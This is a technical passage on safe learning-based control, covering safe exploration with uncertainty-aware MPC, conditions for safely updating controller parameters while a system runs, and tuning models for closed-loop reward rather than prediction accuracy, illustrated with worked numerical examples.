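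The test also has to cover the states between grid points. Berkenkamp and colleagues require v to fall by at least L_Δv·τ at each grid point, where τ is the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point and L_Δv follows from the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. If the slope of the policy in the running example is at most 1, then L_Δv is 3.4, and v must fall by at least 0.034 when τ = 0.01. No action can achieve this when |x| is below 0.034, so the proof relies on the initial policy there. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million.

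They applied a practical version to a simulated inverted pendulum, where it improved a neural-network policy without letting the pendulum fall. This method computes a policy in advance and needs a grid, whereas MPC can check one plan at a time without a grid.

### Plans that return to a safe set

A controller can also let the system leave a known safe set if it has a plan that will bring the system back. The MPC scheme in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) requires every plan to end in the safe set for all dynamics within the Gaussian process's confidence bounds. It assumes a backup controller that can keep the system within its constraints forever from any state in that set.

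The optimiser checks this with a sequence of ellipsoids, each of which contains every state the system could have reached by that step. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, it proceeds as follows:

1. Linearise a simple physical model at the centre of the current ellipsoid and use it to map the ellipsoid forward.
2. Shift the result by the Gaussian process's predicted correction, and widen it by the confidence bound β·σ at the centre.
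3. Widen it further by a Lipschitz bound on how much the dynamics could differ away from the centre.
4. Enclose everything in a new ellipsoid.

Like other state-dependent error sets, the ellipsoids are narrower where the model has more data. But each enclosure adds unnecessary volume, so the ellipsoids become more conservative along the plan. A feedback gain chosen in advance counteracts this growth.

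Koller and colleagues prove that their controller satisfies the constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, although they do not prove recursive feasibility. If the next optimisation problem has no solution, the controller follows the rest of its old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The proof places no condition on the objective, so the controller can maximise the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

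Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe set. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could move only one step outside the safe set, and the controller soon learned little more. Four steps gave the best results. With five, the last ellipsoid was initially so large that few exploratory plans could pass the test. The best horizon therefore depends on how much the model has learned, and they suggest lengthening it as learning slows down.

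The optimiser plans two trajectories at once, both starting with the same action. It uses the shorter one to prove that the system can return to safety and the longer one to estimate the cost. Koller and colleagues use a small example to show why it isn't enough to plan without the safety constraint and then take the closest safe action. An agent at position 0 on a number line can move left, stay or move right, but negative positions are off limits. The cost is lowest at −1 and second lowest at 1. A planner that ignores the limit proposes moving left. The closest safe action is to stay, so the agent remains at 0 forever, although it could have moved to 1 at a lower cost.

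In a second simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of a rail. The baseline was an MPC that limits the estimated probability of constraint violations along its plan but does not plan a return. The costs are from the last of eight learning episodes and exclude failed runs.

| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without a return plan | Failures with a return plan | Cost without | Cost with |
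|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a long enough performance plan, ensuring safety reduced performance only slightly. But each percentage comes from only 48 runs, and even if these were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The experiments also depart from the theorem. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 instead of its theoretical value, and they designed the backup controller from the system's true equations, which are unknown when the model has to be learned.

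### Optimistic goals and pessimistic plans

A safe controller that seeks out states where its model is uncertain may still fail to learn what it needs, because it plans the trip with that inaccurate model and may not arrive. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a trip is useful anyway, and that a finite number of trips is enough to learn what the controller needs. The controller learns from a single continuous run, whereas many safe-exploration methods need to reset the system to a starting state.

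Their starting point is the set F_n of all dynamics that fit the Gaussian process's confidence bounds after n updates. They assume bounded noise and a known limit on the RKHS norm, so F_n contains the true dynamics at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. They then sort policies into two sets:

- A policy is in the pessimistic set if it respects the constraints and ends in the safe set for every model in F_n and every possible noise sequence.
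- A policy is in the optimistic set if it does so for at least one model in F_n, with an extra margin ε to each constraint.

If we ignore the margin, every pessimistic policy is truly safe, and every truly safe policy is optimistic. Learning shrinks F_n, which brings the pessimistic and optimistic sets closer together.

In the running example, let b lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and let the safe set be |x| ≤ 0.5. From x = 0.3, a policy first applies u = 0.1 and then brakes fully. Under the worst disturbances, the state ends at 0.652 − 0.18b, which is 0.436 for b = 1.2 but 0.508 for b = 0.8. The policy is therefore in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic set, and the controller is not allowed to use it yet. The policy joins the pessimistic set once b is known from the data to be at least 0.845.

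To explore, the controller looks for a pessimistic policy that, under at least one model in F_n, passes through a state and action where the width of the confidence interval is at least ε_d. It runs this policy, adds the measurements to the model and searches again. If the actual path stays close to the planned one, the system passes near the uncertain point and measures there. If the path strays further than noise and small model errors can explain, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the measurements there are informative too. In both cases, the data include at least one point with a width of ε_c or more, where

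ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η), with S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

Here η is the largest possible noise, H is the length of the plan, and L and L_w are Lipschitz constants of the closed-loop dynamics and of the interval width. (This is the version in the proof. The main text has a smaller sum, with powers of L alone.)

Noise and instability limit how much the controller can learn. With ε_c = 0.01, η = 0.1, L_w = 0.1 and ten steps, the formula gives ε_d = 0.48 for L = 1.2. The controller would stop exploring while its predictions were still uncertain by almost half the distance from the target to the limit. Feedback that halves deviations at each step lowers L to 0.5 and ε_d to 0.037. Without noise, ε_d would be 0.053 even with L = 1.2. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that noise limits how small the tolerance ε can be.

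Exploration ends when no pessimistic policy can reach a width of ε_d under any model in F_n. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints throughout and the search ends after at most n* rounds. By then, the pessimistic set covers every policy that is truly safe with margin ε and that the controller can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The controller may first have to move to a different starting point within the safe set. Halving ε_c at least quadruples n*.

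### Stopping when the task no longer needs more data

Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the task involves only a few of them. The second algorithm in the paper, SageDynX, works towards a reward and explores only as far as the reward requires:

1. Find the highest reward that any optimistic policy could achieve with any model in F_n. This is an upper bound on what is possible.
2. Find the pessimistic policy with the highest guaranteed reward, which is its predicted reward minus a penalty for model uncertainty along its path.
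3. If the guaranteed reward is within Kε of the upper bound, for a fixed constant K, return to the safe set and use the pessimistic policy from then on.
4. Otherwise, run a pessimistic policy that promises both useful data and progress on the task. Replan as soon as an informative measurement arrives.

The controller always has a safe way back but can replan without taking it. If it finds no informative point from its current state, it returns to the safe set and searches again from there. It is again guaranteed to stay safe at all times and to finish exploring within n* rounds. The final policy is within Kε of the best policy that starts anywhere in the safe set, satisfies the constraints with margin ε and belongs to the connected set described above. This bound applies only to the reward over a finite horizon.

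For their reward guarantee, Prajapat and colleagues require the model to be accurate to within ε_c for every action inside the safe set before the task begins. This requirement is more limiting than it may seem. In the running example, it would leave almost nothing to learn, because an error in b affects the model equally at every state. The theorem suits systems whose unfamiliar behaviour lies outside the safe set, such as a drone that experiences strong aerodynamic effects only at high speed.

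The tests of SageDynX used two simulations, with ten random seeds each. A drone with six state variables had to follow a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and a car with four state variables had to follow a race track. Performance was measured as the accumulated distance from a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX reduced this distance by an order of magnitude compared with a controller that did not learn and with one that explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before pursuing the task. Planning for the car took about 32 milliseconds per step on a processor with a graphics card.

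Some of the advantage over the two-stage controller comes from how long the experimenters made that controller explore. No baseline keeps learning from normal operation without deliberately exploring, so the comparison does not show how much exploration itself contributed. The implementation replaces the set of all plausible models with a finite sample and allows only affine feedback policies. Prajapat and colleagues cite their own earlier work for the claim that this preserves the safety guarantee.

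The optimistic goal makes the finite-time guarantee possible. According to Prajapat and colleagues, a 2023 method by Soloperto and co-authors looks for data that would be informative even in the worst case. Fewer plans meet this requirement as the model becomes more uncertain, so exploration is hardest when it is most needed. That method's guarantee is also only asymptotic.

### The price of safe exploration

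All of these uncertainty-directed methods need a safe set before they have learned anything. In the running example, an engineer who knows only that b is at least 0.3 cannot start, because the safe set is empty for any b below 0.4. The first data must then come from elsewhere, such as a test rig where a violation does no harm. A controller that a plant has used for years may also provide a starting set, if its records and the plant's physics support a proof.

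Some safe behaviour can remain undiscovered even with unlimited data. Consider a wheeled robot that could drive all the way around a pillar and return to its starting area. Any gradual change from a short trip near the start to a full loop includes a path that hits the pillar. The loop is safe, but it lies outside the connected set of policies, so the exploration guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues does not cover it. The controller may still find the loop if the model generalises well enough for the controller to certify the loop directly. The same paper also proves that, for two common kernels, the number of measurements any algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so the amount of data required is not just a weakness of their algorithm.

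Lastly, an overly cautious controller collects data of little value. Suppose b = 1, the engineer knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the disturbance is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Data from 20 actions of size 0.05 narrow b to an interval 0.38 wide on average, barely narrower than the original 0.4. Actions of size 0.3 reduce the width to 0.06. They are safe if the controller always pushes against the current deviation, since the state then never moves beyond 0.46 for any b in the range, and the safe set for b = 0.8 extends to 0.7. The larger actions keep the state moving around the target for 20 steps when it could have settled, but they extend the proven safe set from 0.7 to about 0.95. The controller can use the added region only after it has safely switched to the new model.

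## Changing the model while the system is running

A system with a learning controller can violate its constraints or diverge when one version of the controller replaces another, even if every version has a valid proof of safety and stability. Each safety proof covers only a certain set of states, and the system may be outside the new version's set when the update happens. Each stability proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which usually changes with the parameters, so its value may increase at the update.

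### Safe controllers in an unsafe sequence

Suppose the running example has b = 1 and an assumed disturbance bound of 0.1, so every state up to 1.0 is safe. The state is 0.9 when new data show a disturbance of 0.15. The designer raises the bound to 0.15, which shrinks the safe set to |x| ≤ (0.3 − 0.15)/0.2 = 0.75, so the controller's safety proof no longer covers x = 0.9. Even with full braking, the worst disturbance now takes the state to 0.93, 0.966 and then 1.009, which exceeds its limit.

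Rejecting this update would not make the system safe, because the old error set was wrong and 0.9 was never a safe state. Delaying a voluntary update, however, can keep the system safe. For example, a designer might raise the tube's feedback gain K from 0.4 to 0.7 to narrow the tube. With |w| ≤ 0.1, both two-step controllers are provably safe, but the old one is feasible for |x| ≤ 0.83 and the new one only for |x| ≤ 0.60. If the gain changes at x = 0.7, the next optimization problem has no solution, but the controller can safely keep the old gain for a while.

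### Stable controllers in an unstable sequence

In a scalar system without limits, switching between stabilising gains is harmless, because a product of factors smaller than 1 is also smaller than 1. With two states it can be fatal. Suppose that two versions of a controller turn the same system into x+ = A1x and x+ = A2x, where

A1 = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] and A2 = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0.5]].

Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so either version alone brings the state to zero. If the controller alternates between them, starting with A2 at the state (1, 0), the state goes to (0.5, 1), then to (1.25, 0.5), and after four steps it is (1.81, 0.75). The product A1A2 has an eigenvalue of about 1.46, so the state eventually grows by about 46% every two steps.

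The instability arises because each version can temporarily enlarge the state before shrinking it. Under A1, the state (0, 1) first moves to (1, 0.5), and A2 then amplifies the component that A1 has just enlarged. Holding each version for longer lets the state decay further before the next switch. If the controller applies each matrix twice in a row, the state still grows by 12% per cycle of four steps. With three applications each, it shrinks by 41% per cycle of six. A minimum time between updates can therefore restore stability, but the designer has to know the closed-loop behaviour to calculate it.

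### Conditions on the parameters and on the state

In the 2022 version of *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees*, Gros and Zanon treat both problems for any robust MPC and any learning method that proposes changes to θ. They require θ to lie in three sets at once:

- Θ_D contains the parameters whose error set covers every recorded transition.
- Θ_F contains the parameters for which the MPC problem is recursively feasible from some non-empty set of states, X_θ.
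- Θ_L contains the parameters for which the optimal cost V_θ is a Lyapunov function. For example, V_θ(x+) ≤ qV_θ(x) + δ may hold for every error in the error set, with q below 1. The state then converges to the set L_θ where V_θ is at most δ/(1 − q).

An ordinary learning step would move θ to θ − αg, where g is the estimated gradient of the closed-loop cost and α is the step size. The next section explains how reward tuning estimates g. In the simplest version, the constrained step moves θ to the nearest point in all three sets. Gros and Zanon show that such points exist if some policy is safe and stable for the whole error set and the MPC has enough adjustable parameters. Their proof builds the MPC from that unknown policy, so it doesn't help find the parameters.

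Membership in these sets makes each version safe and stable by itself. To make the whole sequence safe, the controller may switch to new parameters θ⁺ only when the current state lies in X_θ⁺, so that each version takes over at a state its own proof covers. The sequence is then safe with at least the probability that the error set covers every possible transition. In practice, the controller can solve the old and new problems in parallel and switch as soon as the new one has a solution.

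### When an update has to wait

The state may never enter X_θ⁺, in which case learning stops. To avoid this, the controller can make a smaller update. At x = 0.7, half of the planned gain change gives K = 0.55, but the two-step controller then accepts only states up to 0.68. A quarter of the change gives K = 0.475 and raises the limit to 0.74, so the controller can switch immediately.

Gros and Zanon prove that shortening the step works in general if X_θ changes continuously with θ and the noise doesn't concentrate on single points. As α goes to zero, the old and new sets become almost identical. The update would be blocked forever only if the state stayed in the thin strip between them, which the noise makes increasingly unlikely. The argument doesn't cover changes that can't be made in smaller steps, such as replacing one network architecture with another.

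Alternatively, the learner can choose θ⁺ so that X_θ⁺ contains every state the current action might lead to. The update can then take effect at the next step. At x = 0.7, the old controller brakes fully, so the next state is at most 0.64 and the gain can rise to 0.62 straight away.

The third option is to wait. Even the old terminal law, u = −0.4x, brings the state from 0.7 to below 0.60 within four steps under the worst disturbance, and the controller can then adopt K = 0.7 in full.

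The first simulation by Gros and Zanon compares the shortened and the constrained step. The system is x+ = 1.1x + 0.1u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and the state must not exceed 0.1. The controller applies the permitted action closest to −Kx + a, and learning adjusts K and a. Actions may not exceed 10 − 0.5K, so a higher K leaves less force to push the state up from far below. The cost is lowest near x = 40, so it is optimal to hold the state as close to the limit as is safe. Starting from K = 2 and a = 0, learning reaches the optimum, K = 11 and a = 0.9, in one gradient step.

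The system starts at x = −8 and cannot use this result yet. With K = 11, the largest action is 4.5, which takes the state to −8.35 even without a disturbance, and from there it would drift away permanently. Gros and Zanon report that the old parameters work from −8.9 upwards and the new ones from −4.4, whereas the system's equation gives −8 and −3.5 under the worst disturbance. The solver alone would not detect the problem, because the only state limit is the upper one and the optimisation has a solution at −8 for either gain. Checking that the new problem has a solution therefore protects the system only if the problem includes a terminal set or some other condition that excludes such states.

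In the shortened-step method, the controller multiplies α by 0.9 after every failed check. The parameters start to change once the step is small enough and the state has moved closer. The constrained method updates at every time step, but each update lowers the largest available action and so slows the system's return. Both methods reach the optimum, but the constrained method reaches it later.

### Stability while the parameters change

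For stability, Gros and Zanon look at the state and the parameters together. They assume that learning converges to some θ*, with every update reducing the distance to θ* to at most r times its previous value, where r is below 1. They also assume that an update changes V_θ(x) by at most m times the distance the parameters move. Their Lyapunov function is

Φ(x, θ) = V_θ(x) + ζ·|θ − θ*|.

Between updates, the second term is constant, and V_θ falls while the state is outside L_θ. Suppose the distance to θ* is d just before an update.

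1. The parameters move by at most (1 + r)d, so V_θ rises by at most m(1 + r)d.
2. The second term falls by at least ζ(1 − r)d.
3. With ζ ≥ m(1 + r)/(1 − r), the fall is at least as large as the rise, so the update does not increase Φ.

For r = 0.9, this means ζ ≥ 19m. The state may move away from the target for a while after an update, but the remaining distance to θ* limits the total rise in V_θ. Alternating between A1 and A2 violates the convergence assumption because the parameters never settle.

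Learning from noisy data also violates this condition, at least eventually, because the estimated gradient never becomes exact. Gros and Zanon therefore treat the distance to θ* as a disturbance and prove a weaker result: the closed loop is input-to-state stable, and the effect of learning disappears as the parameters converge. This result guarantees little for a learner that keeps making large changes, since the bound on the state may then also be large.

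In Gros and Zanon's second simulation, position and velocity must each stay between −1 and 1, while the cost pulls the position towards −3. The controller is a tube-based MPC with a horizon of 50 steps. Learning adjusts the cost, the reference point and the shape of the error set after every 20 steps, while the linear model stays fixed. In the early batches, V_θ sometimes rises at an update and falls again before the next one, whereas Φ falls throughout with ζ = 0.1. They computed Φ using the average of the last 100 parameter vectors as θ*, so this check is possible only after learning has finished. Their step-shortening rule never rejected or shortened an update in this run, so it remains untested on anything harder than the scalar system.

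### Parameter sets that only shrink

Some adaptive MPC methods need no feasibility check at each update, because updating the model never makes the problem harder to solve. In *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer start from a known set of possible parameters for a linear model and use set-membership identification to shrink the set with each new transition. The tube must contain the actual path for every parameter value that remains.

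Any plan that worked for the old parameter set also works for a subset of it. The shifted plan therefore stays valid after the update, and the terminal set, computed in advance for the whole initial parameter set, covers the plan's last step. In the running example, suppose the true value of b is 1 and the controller starts with bounds of 0.8 and 1.2. After one step of full braking with w = −0.05, the lower bound can be raised to 0.83. The proven safe set grows from 0.7 to 0.75 and still contains every state it did before.

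As in learning-based MPC, the controller predicts the cost with a separate parameter estimate, which can change freely within the initial set without affecting the constraints. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the sum of squared states is at most a weighted sum, with constant weights, of the squared initial state, the squared initial parameter error and the sum of squared disturbances. This bound holds even if the estimate does not converge. To limit computation, they fix the directions of the parameter set's faces and move the faces only inwards.

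The drawback is that one feedback gain must stabilise the system for every parameter in the initial set, with one common Lyapunov function. In the running example without limits, such a gain exists if the largest possible b is less than 11 times the smallest. No such gain exists if the designer doesn't know the sign of b.

Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, drop this requirement and compute a new gain, terminal set and tube shape for each new estimate. They accept an update only if it passes three tests:

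- The new model has a stabilising gain and a robustly invariant terminal set.
- One step under the new model and gain takes the terminal cost from its old value to a new value that is lower by at least a stage cost, which they compute with the old gain.
- The new MPC problem has a solution at the current state.

If any test fails, the controller returns to the previous estimate and gain, although the parameter set may still shrink. The condition on the terminal cost rules out switching like the alternation between A1 and A2, which diverged. No terminal costs could satisfy the condition for both the switch from A1 to A2 and the switch back, because the alternation would then be stable.

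However, their method is sometimes the more demanding one. It treats the parameter error as part of the disturbance and assumes that every model in the initial set has a terminal set under the resulting error set. If b lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the first estimate is 1, the combined error can reach 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22. With b = 0.6, the input can counteract at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so that model has no terminal set. Yet the single gain K = 0.8 keeps |x| ≤ 0.375 invariant for every b in that range under the original disturbance.

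*Safe Learning in Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Buerger, Cannon and Doff-Sotta, 2024) models a nonlinear system as a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. The method works with any learning algorithm whose set of possible weights contains the true weights and never grows. The paper proves that the optimization problem stays feasible and that the long-run average cost stays below a bound computed in advance. A neural network could fit this form if learning changed only its last layer. Retraining all the layers does not normally produce a set of possible weights that never grows.

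### Limiting the updates themselves

Other rules restrict the learner more directly. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) confines each step of the parameter estimator to a polytope chosen so that the next MPC problem has a solution. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) monitors a statistic and, when it exceeds a threshold for acceptable operation, adjusts the MPC parameters by reinforcement learning to bring it back below. Such a threshold can reduce the number of updates, but the safety proof covers the new parameters only if they pass one of the acceptance tests above.

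For neural-network controllers other than MPC, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, make the permitted update depend on the size of the state. Let G be the gain of the system, the largest factor by which it can amplify its inputs, and let M be the gain of the new controller. The i-th update may take place only if

G(M + 1)|x| ≤ r_i,

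where r_i is a budget set by the designer. With G = 2 and a budget of 0.6, the new controller may have a gain of up to 2 at |x| = 0.1 but only 0.5 at |x| = 0.2. From |x| = 0.3 onwards, the old controller stays in place. Each update can add at most r_i to the size of the trajectory, so a sequence of budgets with a finite total keeps the loop stable after any number of updates.

In a simulation of two robots passing through a narrow gap, updating the controller every two steps lowered the average cost over 50 runs by 35.1% compared with a controller trained in advance. With sudden pushes added, the reduction was 40.3%. These figures measure the benefit of adapting, not of the update test. The method needs a system that is already stable or has a stabilising controller, and a model accurate enough to reconstruct past disturbances. Saccani and colleagues leave robustness to model error for future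 work, and their theorem covers stability but not state limits.

### When an observation falls outside the error set

All these acceptance rules depend on the old controller remaining safe until an update is accepted. This fails when an error falls outside W, because the old parameters are then no longer in Θ_D. Shortening the update step to stay closer to them therefore does not recover a valid controller, and the optimization problem with the new parameters may have no solution at the current state.

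Zanon and Gros enlarge the error bound W at once. This is the right response, because planning with a disproved bound only hides the danger. If the state is in the feasible set of the new problem, the controller can switch to it and the guarantee applies again from that point, though future errors may exceed the new bound too. Otherwise the controller needs a fallback, such as softened constraints or an emergency shutdown, and has no guarantee until the state enters the new feasible set.

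The situation is often less serious than the worst case. If the disturbance is uniformly distributed, full braking at x = 0.9 with the new bound of 0.15 has a 40% chance of returning the state to the safe set in one step. A violation takes at least three steps with disturbances close to their maximum. A designer can also prepare by using a larger W from the start. With a bound of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the observation in the first example would have required no update, but the controller would never have accepted states beyond 0.75.

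Adaptive MPC has the same problem when the remaining parameter set becomes empty. The controller then has to restart from a larger set, which makes the MPC problem harder, so there may no longer be a safe plan from the current state.

### Drift in the plant

Using a parameter set that only shrinks also assumes that the true parameters stay constant. Suppose the controller has correctly narrowed b to between 0.95 and 1.05, and wear then reduces the true value to 0.8. The controller still uses a safe set of |x| ≤ 0.925, but the true safe set is now |x| ≤ 0.7. If the disturbance is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, a step of full braking has only a 22.5% probability of contradicting the whole parameter set. With actions of size 0.05, the probability falls to 3.75%. Until a contradiction occurs, the data may shrink the set to a misleadingly narrow interval near 0.95.

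Lorenzen and colleagues handle slow drift by assuming a maximum parameter change per step. After each update, they widen the parameter set by that amount, without going beyond the initial set. With a maximum change of 0.01, the interval from 0.95 to 1.05 becomes 0.94 to 1.06 after one step without informative data, and after 15 steps it is back at 0.8 to 1.2. The controller must therefore keep collecting informative data to prevent the set from widening.

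The planner accounts in advance for the set growing again, which could otherwise make the next problem infeasible. For a point ten steps ahead, it uses the set widened ten times. One step later, the same point is nine steps ahead and its set is no larger than in the old plan, so the shifted plan remains valid.

The constraints still hold under this assumption, but the proof that bounded the sum of squared states no longer works, because the parameter estimate now lags behind the true values. Lorenzen and colleagues recommend basing the cost on a single estimate only when the parameters drift slowly and the inputs keep providing information about them. Otherwise they suggest minimising the worst-case cost over the whole parameter set. Neither version covers a sudden fault that changes b by more than the assumed amount in one step.

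## Tuning the model for reward instead of prediction accuracy

The acceptance rules for updates restrict when a new θ may take effect, but not how the learner chooses it. Tuning θ for reward often produces a model that predicts less accurately than the one it replaces, even though the controller performs better.

### Why the best-fitting model can give a worse controller

System identification minimises the average prediction error, but engineers judge a controller by its closed-loop cost. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. If the model can match the system exactly, the mismatch doesn't matter. Otherwise some error remains, and a least-squares fit gives a harmless error the same weight as an equally large one that causes the system to break a limit.

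A simpler version of the running example shows the effect. Deviations no longer grow by themselves:

x+ = x + u + w, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1.

The model is x+ = x + u + θ, where the offset θ is the only parameter. Higher states earn more, but each unit above the limit of 1 incurs a penalty ρ, so the measured cost of reaching a state x is

−x + ρ·max(x − 1, 0).

The controller steers the predicted state to exactly 1 by applying u = 1 − x − θ. The actual next state is then 1 − θ + w, so a positive θ acts as a safety margin. For θ between −0.1 and 0.1, the expected cost is

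−1 + θ + ρ(0.1 − θ)²/0.4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best θ as 0.1 − 0.2/ρ for any ρ ≥ 1. The state exceeds its limit whenever w > θ, which happens with probability 1/ρ at this θ.

| Penalty ρ | Best θ | Violations with best θ | Cost with best θ | Cost with θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.033 | 67% | −0.967 | −0.963 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | −0.950 | −0.950 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 10% | −0.910 | −0.750 |
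| 100 | 0.098 | 1% | −0.901 | 1.500 |

With enough data, identification gives θ = 0 whatever the penalty, because w averages zero. With this unbiased model, the controller breaks the limit half the time. For a penalty of ρ = 10, reward tuning raises the root-mean-square prediction error from 0.058 to 0.099, but it lowers the cost and cuts violations to 10%. For a lower penalty of ρ = 1.5, reward tuning biases the model in the unsafe direction, and the controller breaks the limit more often than with the unbiased model.

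Unlike the exact penalties that soften constraints inside the planner, no finite penalty eliminates violations when the model is tuned for reward. Tuning trades a guaranteed loss of reward against violations that happen only sometimes, so accepting a few violations always gives a higher penalized reward.

### How a wrong model can still give the optimal policy

An offset can correct only a simple error. Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much more general result: MPC can produce the optimal policy with a wrong model f if its costs compensate for the error. Let V* and Q* be the optimal value and action-value functions of the real system. The MPC uses V* as its terminal cost and the stage cost

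ℓ̂(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − γV*(f(x, u)).

If the model is exact, ℓ̂ equals the original stage cost. For a wrong deterministic model, the proof goes as follows.

1. The total cost of a plan is the sum of γ^k·[Q*(x_k, u_k) − γV*(x_(k+1))] for k = 0 to N − 1, plus γ^N·V*(x_N), because the plan's states satisfy x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k).
2. Each −γ^(k+1)·V*(x_(k+1)) can be paired with the Q* term of the following step. The last one cancels the terminal cost.
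3. What remains is Q*(x_0, u_0) plus the sum of γ^k·[Q*(x_k, u_k) − V*(x_k)] for k = 1 to N − 1.
4. Each bracket in this sum is the advantage of an action under the optimal policy. It is never negative, and it is zero for the optimal action.
5. The optimal policy therefore minimises every term at once. The first action of the plan is optimal for the real system, and the plan's total cost is V*(x_0).

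The proof does not assume that f is accurate. It also works for stochastic models if expected values replace the model's predictions. This includes scenario trees, whose branches and probabilities then become part of θ.

Gros and Zanon illustrate the theorem with the unconstrained system x+ = x + u, the stage cost x² + 2u² and γ = 1. The optimal policy is u = −0.5x, and V* is 2x². If the model is x+ = 2x + u, which doubles x at each step when u = 0, the theorem's stage cost is −5x² − 4xu + 2u². With this cost and the terminal cost 2x², the MPC still applies u = −0.5x for any horizon.

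One of the theorem's two conditions is that V* must be finite along the model's trajectories under the optimal policy. This can fail when there are hard constraints, because V* is infinite outside the safe set. In the running example with b = 1, the state 0.9 is safe. But a model with b = 0.5 predicts that the next three states will be 0.93, 0.966 and 1.009 even under full braking. The third is outside the safe set, so the theorem doesn't apply from that state for horizons of three steps or more.

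The MPC's adjustable functions must also be flexible enough to represent ℓ̂ and V*. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that no θ achieves this in most non-trivial practical cases. Small errors in these functions can have large effects. In the example with the doubling model, changing the terminal cost from 2x² to 2.1x² moves the controller's gain from the correct 0.5 to 0.54 with a one-step horizon and to 1.32 with a ten-step horizon. With a terminal cost of 1.9x², the optimisation has no minimum for horizons of five steps or more. A longer horizon usually makes MPC less sensitive to its terminal cost, but here it has the opposite effect because the model diverges under the optimal policy.

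### How the learner estimates the gradient

Nobody can compute ℓ̂ without knowing the true dynamics, so Gros and Zanon let reinforcement learning adjust θ from data. Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient g of the closed-loop cost as the average, over the states the system visits, of

(change in the action per unit change in θ) × (change in long-run cost per unit change in the action).

The learner obtains the first factor by differentiating the optimality conditions of the MPC problem it has just solved. It estimates the second from recorded costs. In the one-step example, the first factor is −1, because raising θ lowers the action by the same amount. For θ = 0 and ρ = 10, raising the action slightly lowers the cost by 1 per unit but adds an expected penalty of 10 × 0.5 = 5 per unit, so the second factor is −1 + 5 = 4. The product is g = −4, so the learner raises θ.

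Q-learning adjusts θ until the MPC's action-value function, Q_θ(x, u), matches the measured cost plus γV_θ(x+). The derivatives of Q_θ take little computation once the solver has finished. But Gros and Zanon warn that a closer fit to Q* does not guarantee a better policy, and that Q-learning may stop at a local optimum.

Neither method compares predicted states with actual ones. *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC* (Zanon, Gros and Bemporad, 2019) gives an example in which the model is therefore undetermined. If a one-step controller has a linear model and a quadratic terminal cost, halving the model's coefficients and quadrupling the terminal cost leaves Q_θ unchanged. In the running example, Q-learning therefore can't distinguish the true model 1.2x + u from 0.6x + 0.5u.

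The second model is much less useful for proving safety. Its error set must extend to |w| ≤ 0.85 to cover all permitted states and actions. With errors that large, no policy could guarantee |x| ≤ 1 under the model, so the designer could not prove safety even though the real system is controllable.

### Why the predictions no longer describe the plant

With the doubling model, the controller at x = 0.4 applies the optimal action and predicts the states 0.6, 0.9 and 1.35. The real system moves to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. An operator looking at the plan would conclude that the controller was about to fail.

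Constraints on predicted states also become unreliable. If the planner required |x| ≤ 1, it would reject this plan even though the real state never comes near the limit. With the opposite model error, it would accept plans that break the limit. Gros and Zanon therefore let the learner adjust the state constraints as well. This can restore good behaviour, but satisfying a constraint in the plan then no longer implies that the plant satisfies it.

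The exact-model stability proof also fails, because it requires V_N to fall at the predicted state. Here V_N is 2x², which falls from 0.32 to 0.08 on the real system but would rise to 0.72 at the predicted state. The loop is stable because the optimal policy happens to stabilise the real system, which the designer can't verify from the model. This argument no longer applies if learning stops short of the optimum.

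The designer can keep the predictions meaningful by identifying the model separately and using reward tuning only for the costs and constraints. Zanon and colleagues show that this loses nothing if the remaining parameters are flexible enough and the data cover enough states and actions. In the one-step example, the designer can keep θ = 0 and lower the controller's limit from 1 to 0.92, which gives the same actions as setting θ = 0.08.

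When the MPC's cost function is less flexible, keeping the model fixed can reduce performance. Gros and Zanon simulated a system with two states whose target lies on the lower limit of the first state, while random disturbances push that state below the limit. The MPC started with wrong dynamics and no allowance for the disturbances, so it often violated the limit at first. Q-learning reduced these violations, mainly by changing the cost gradient and adding an offset to the model, as in the one-step example. The model's matrices did not converge to the true ones. When Gros and Zanon kept the model fixed, Q-learning mostly tightened the limits instead. The controller still improved, but it performed worse than when the model could change.

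### Updates that keep the error set valid

A designer can let the learner change the model and still keep a safety proof by requiring the error set to change with it. Gros starts from the ordinary learning step, Δθ = −αg, which is also the solution of the problem

minimise |Δθ|²/(2α) + gᵀΔθ.

The safe version also requires the new error set to cover every recorded transition. The learner may still make the model less accurate, but only if it enlarges the error set accordingly.

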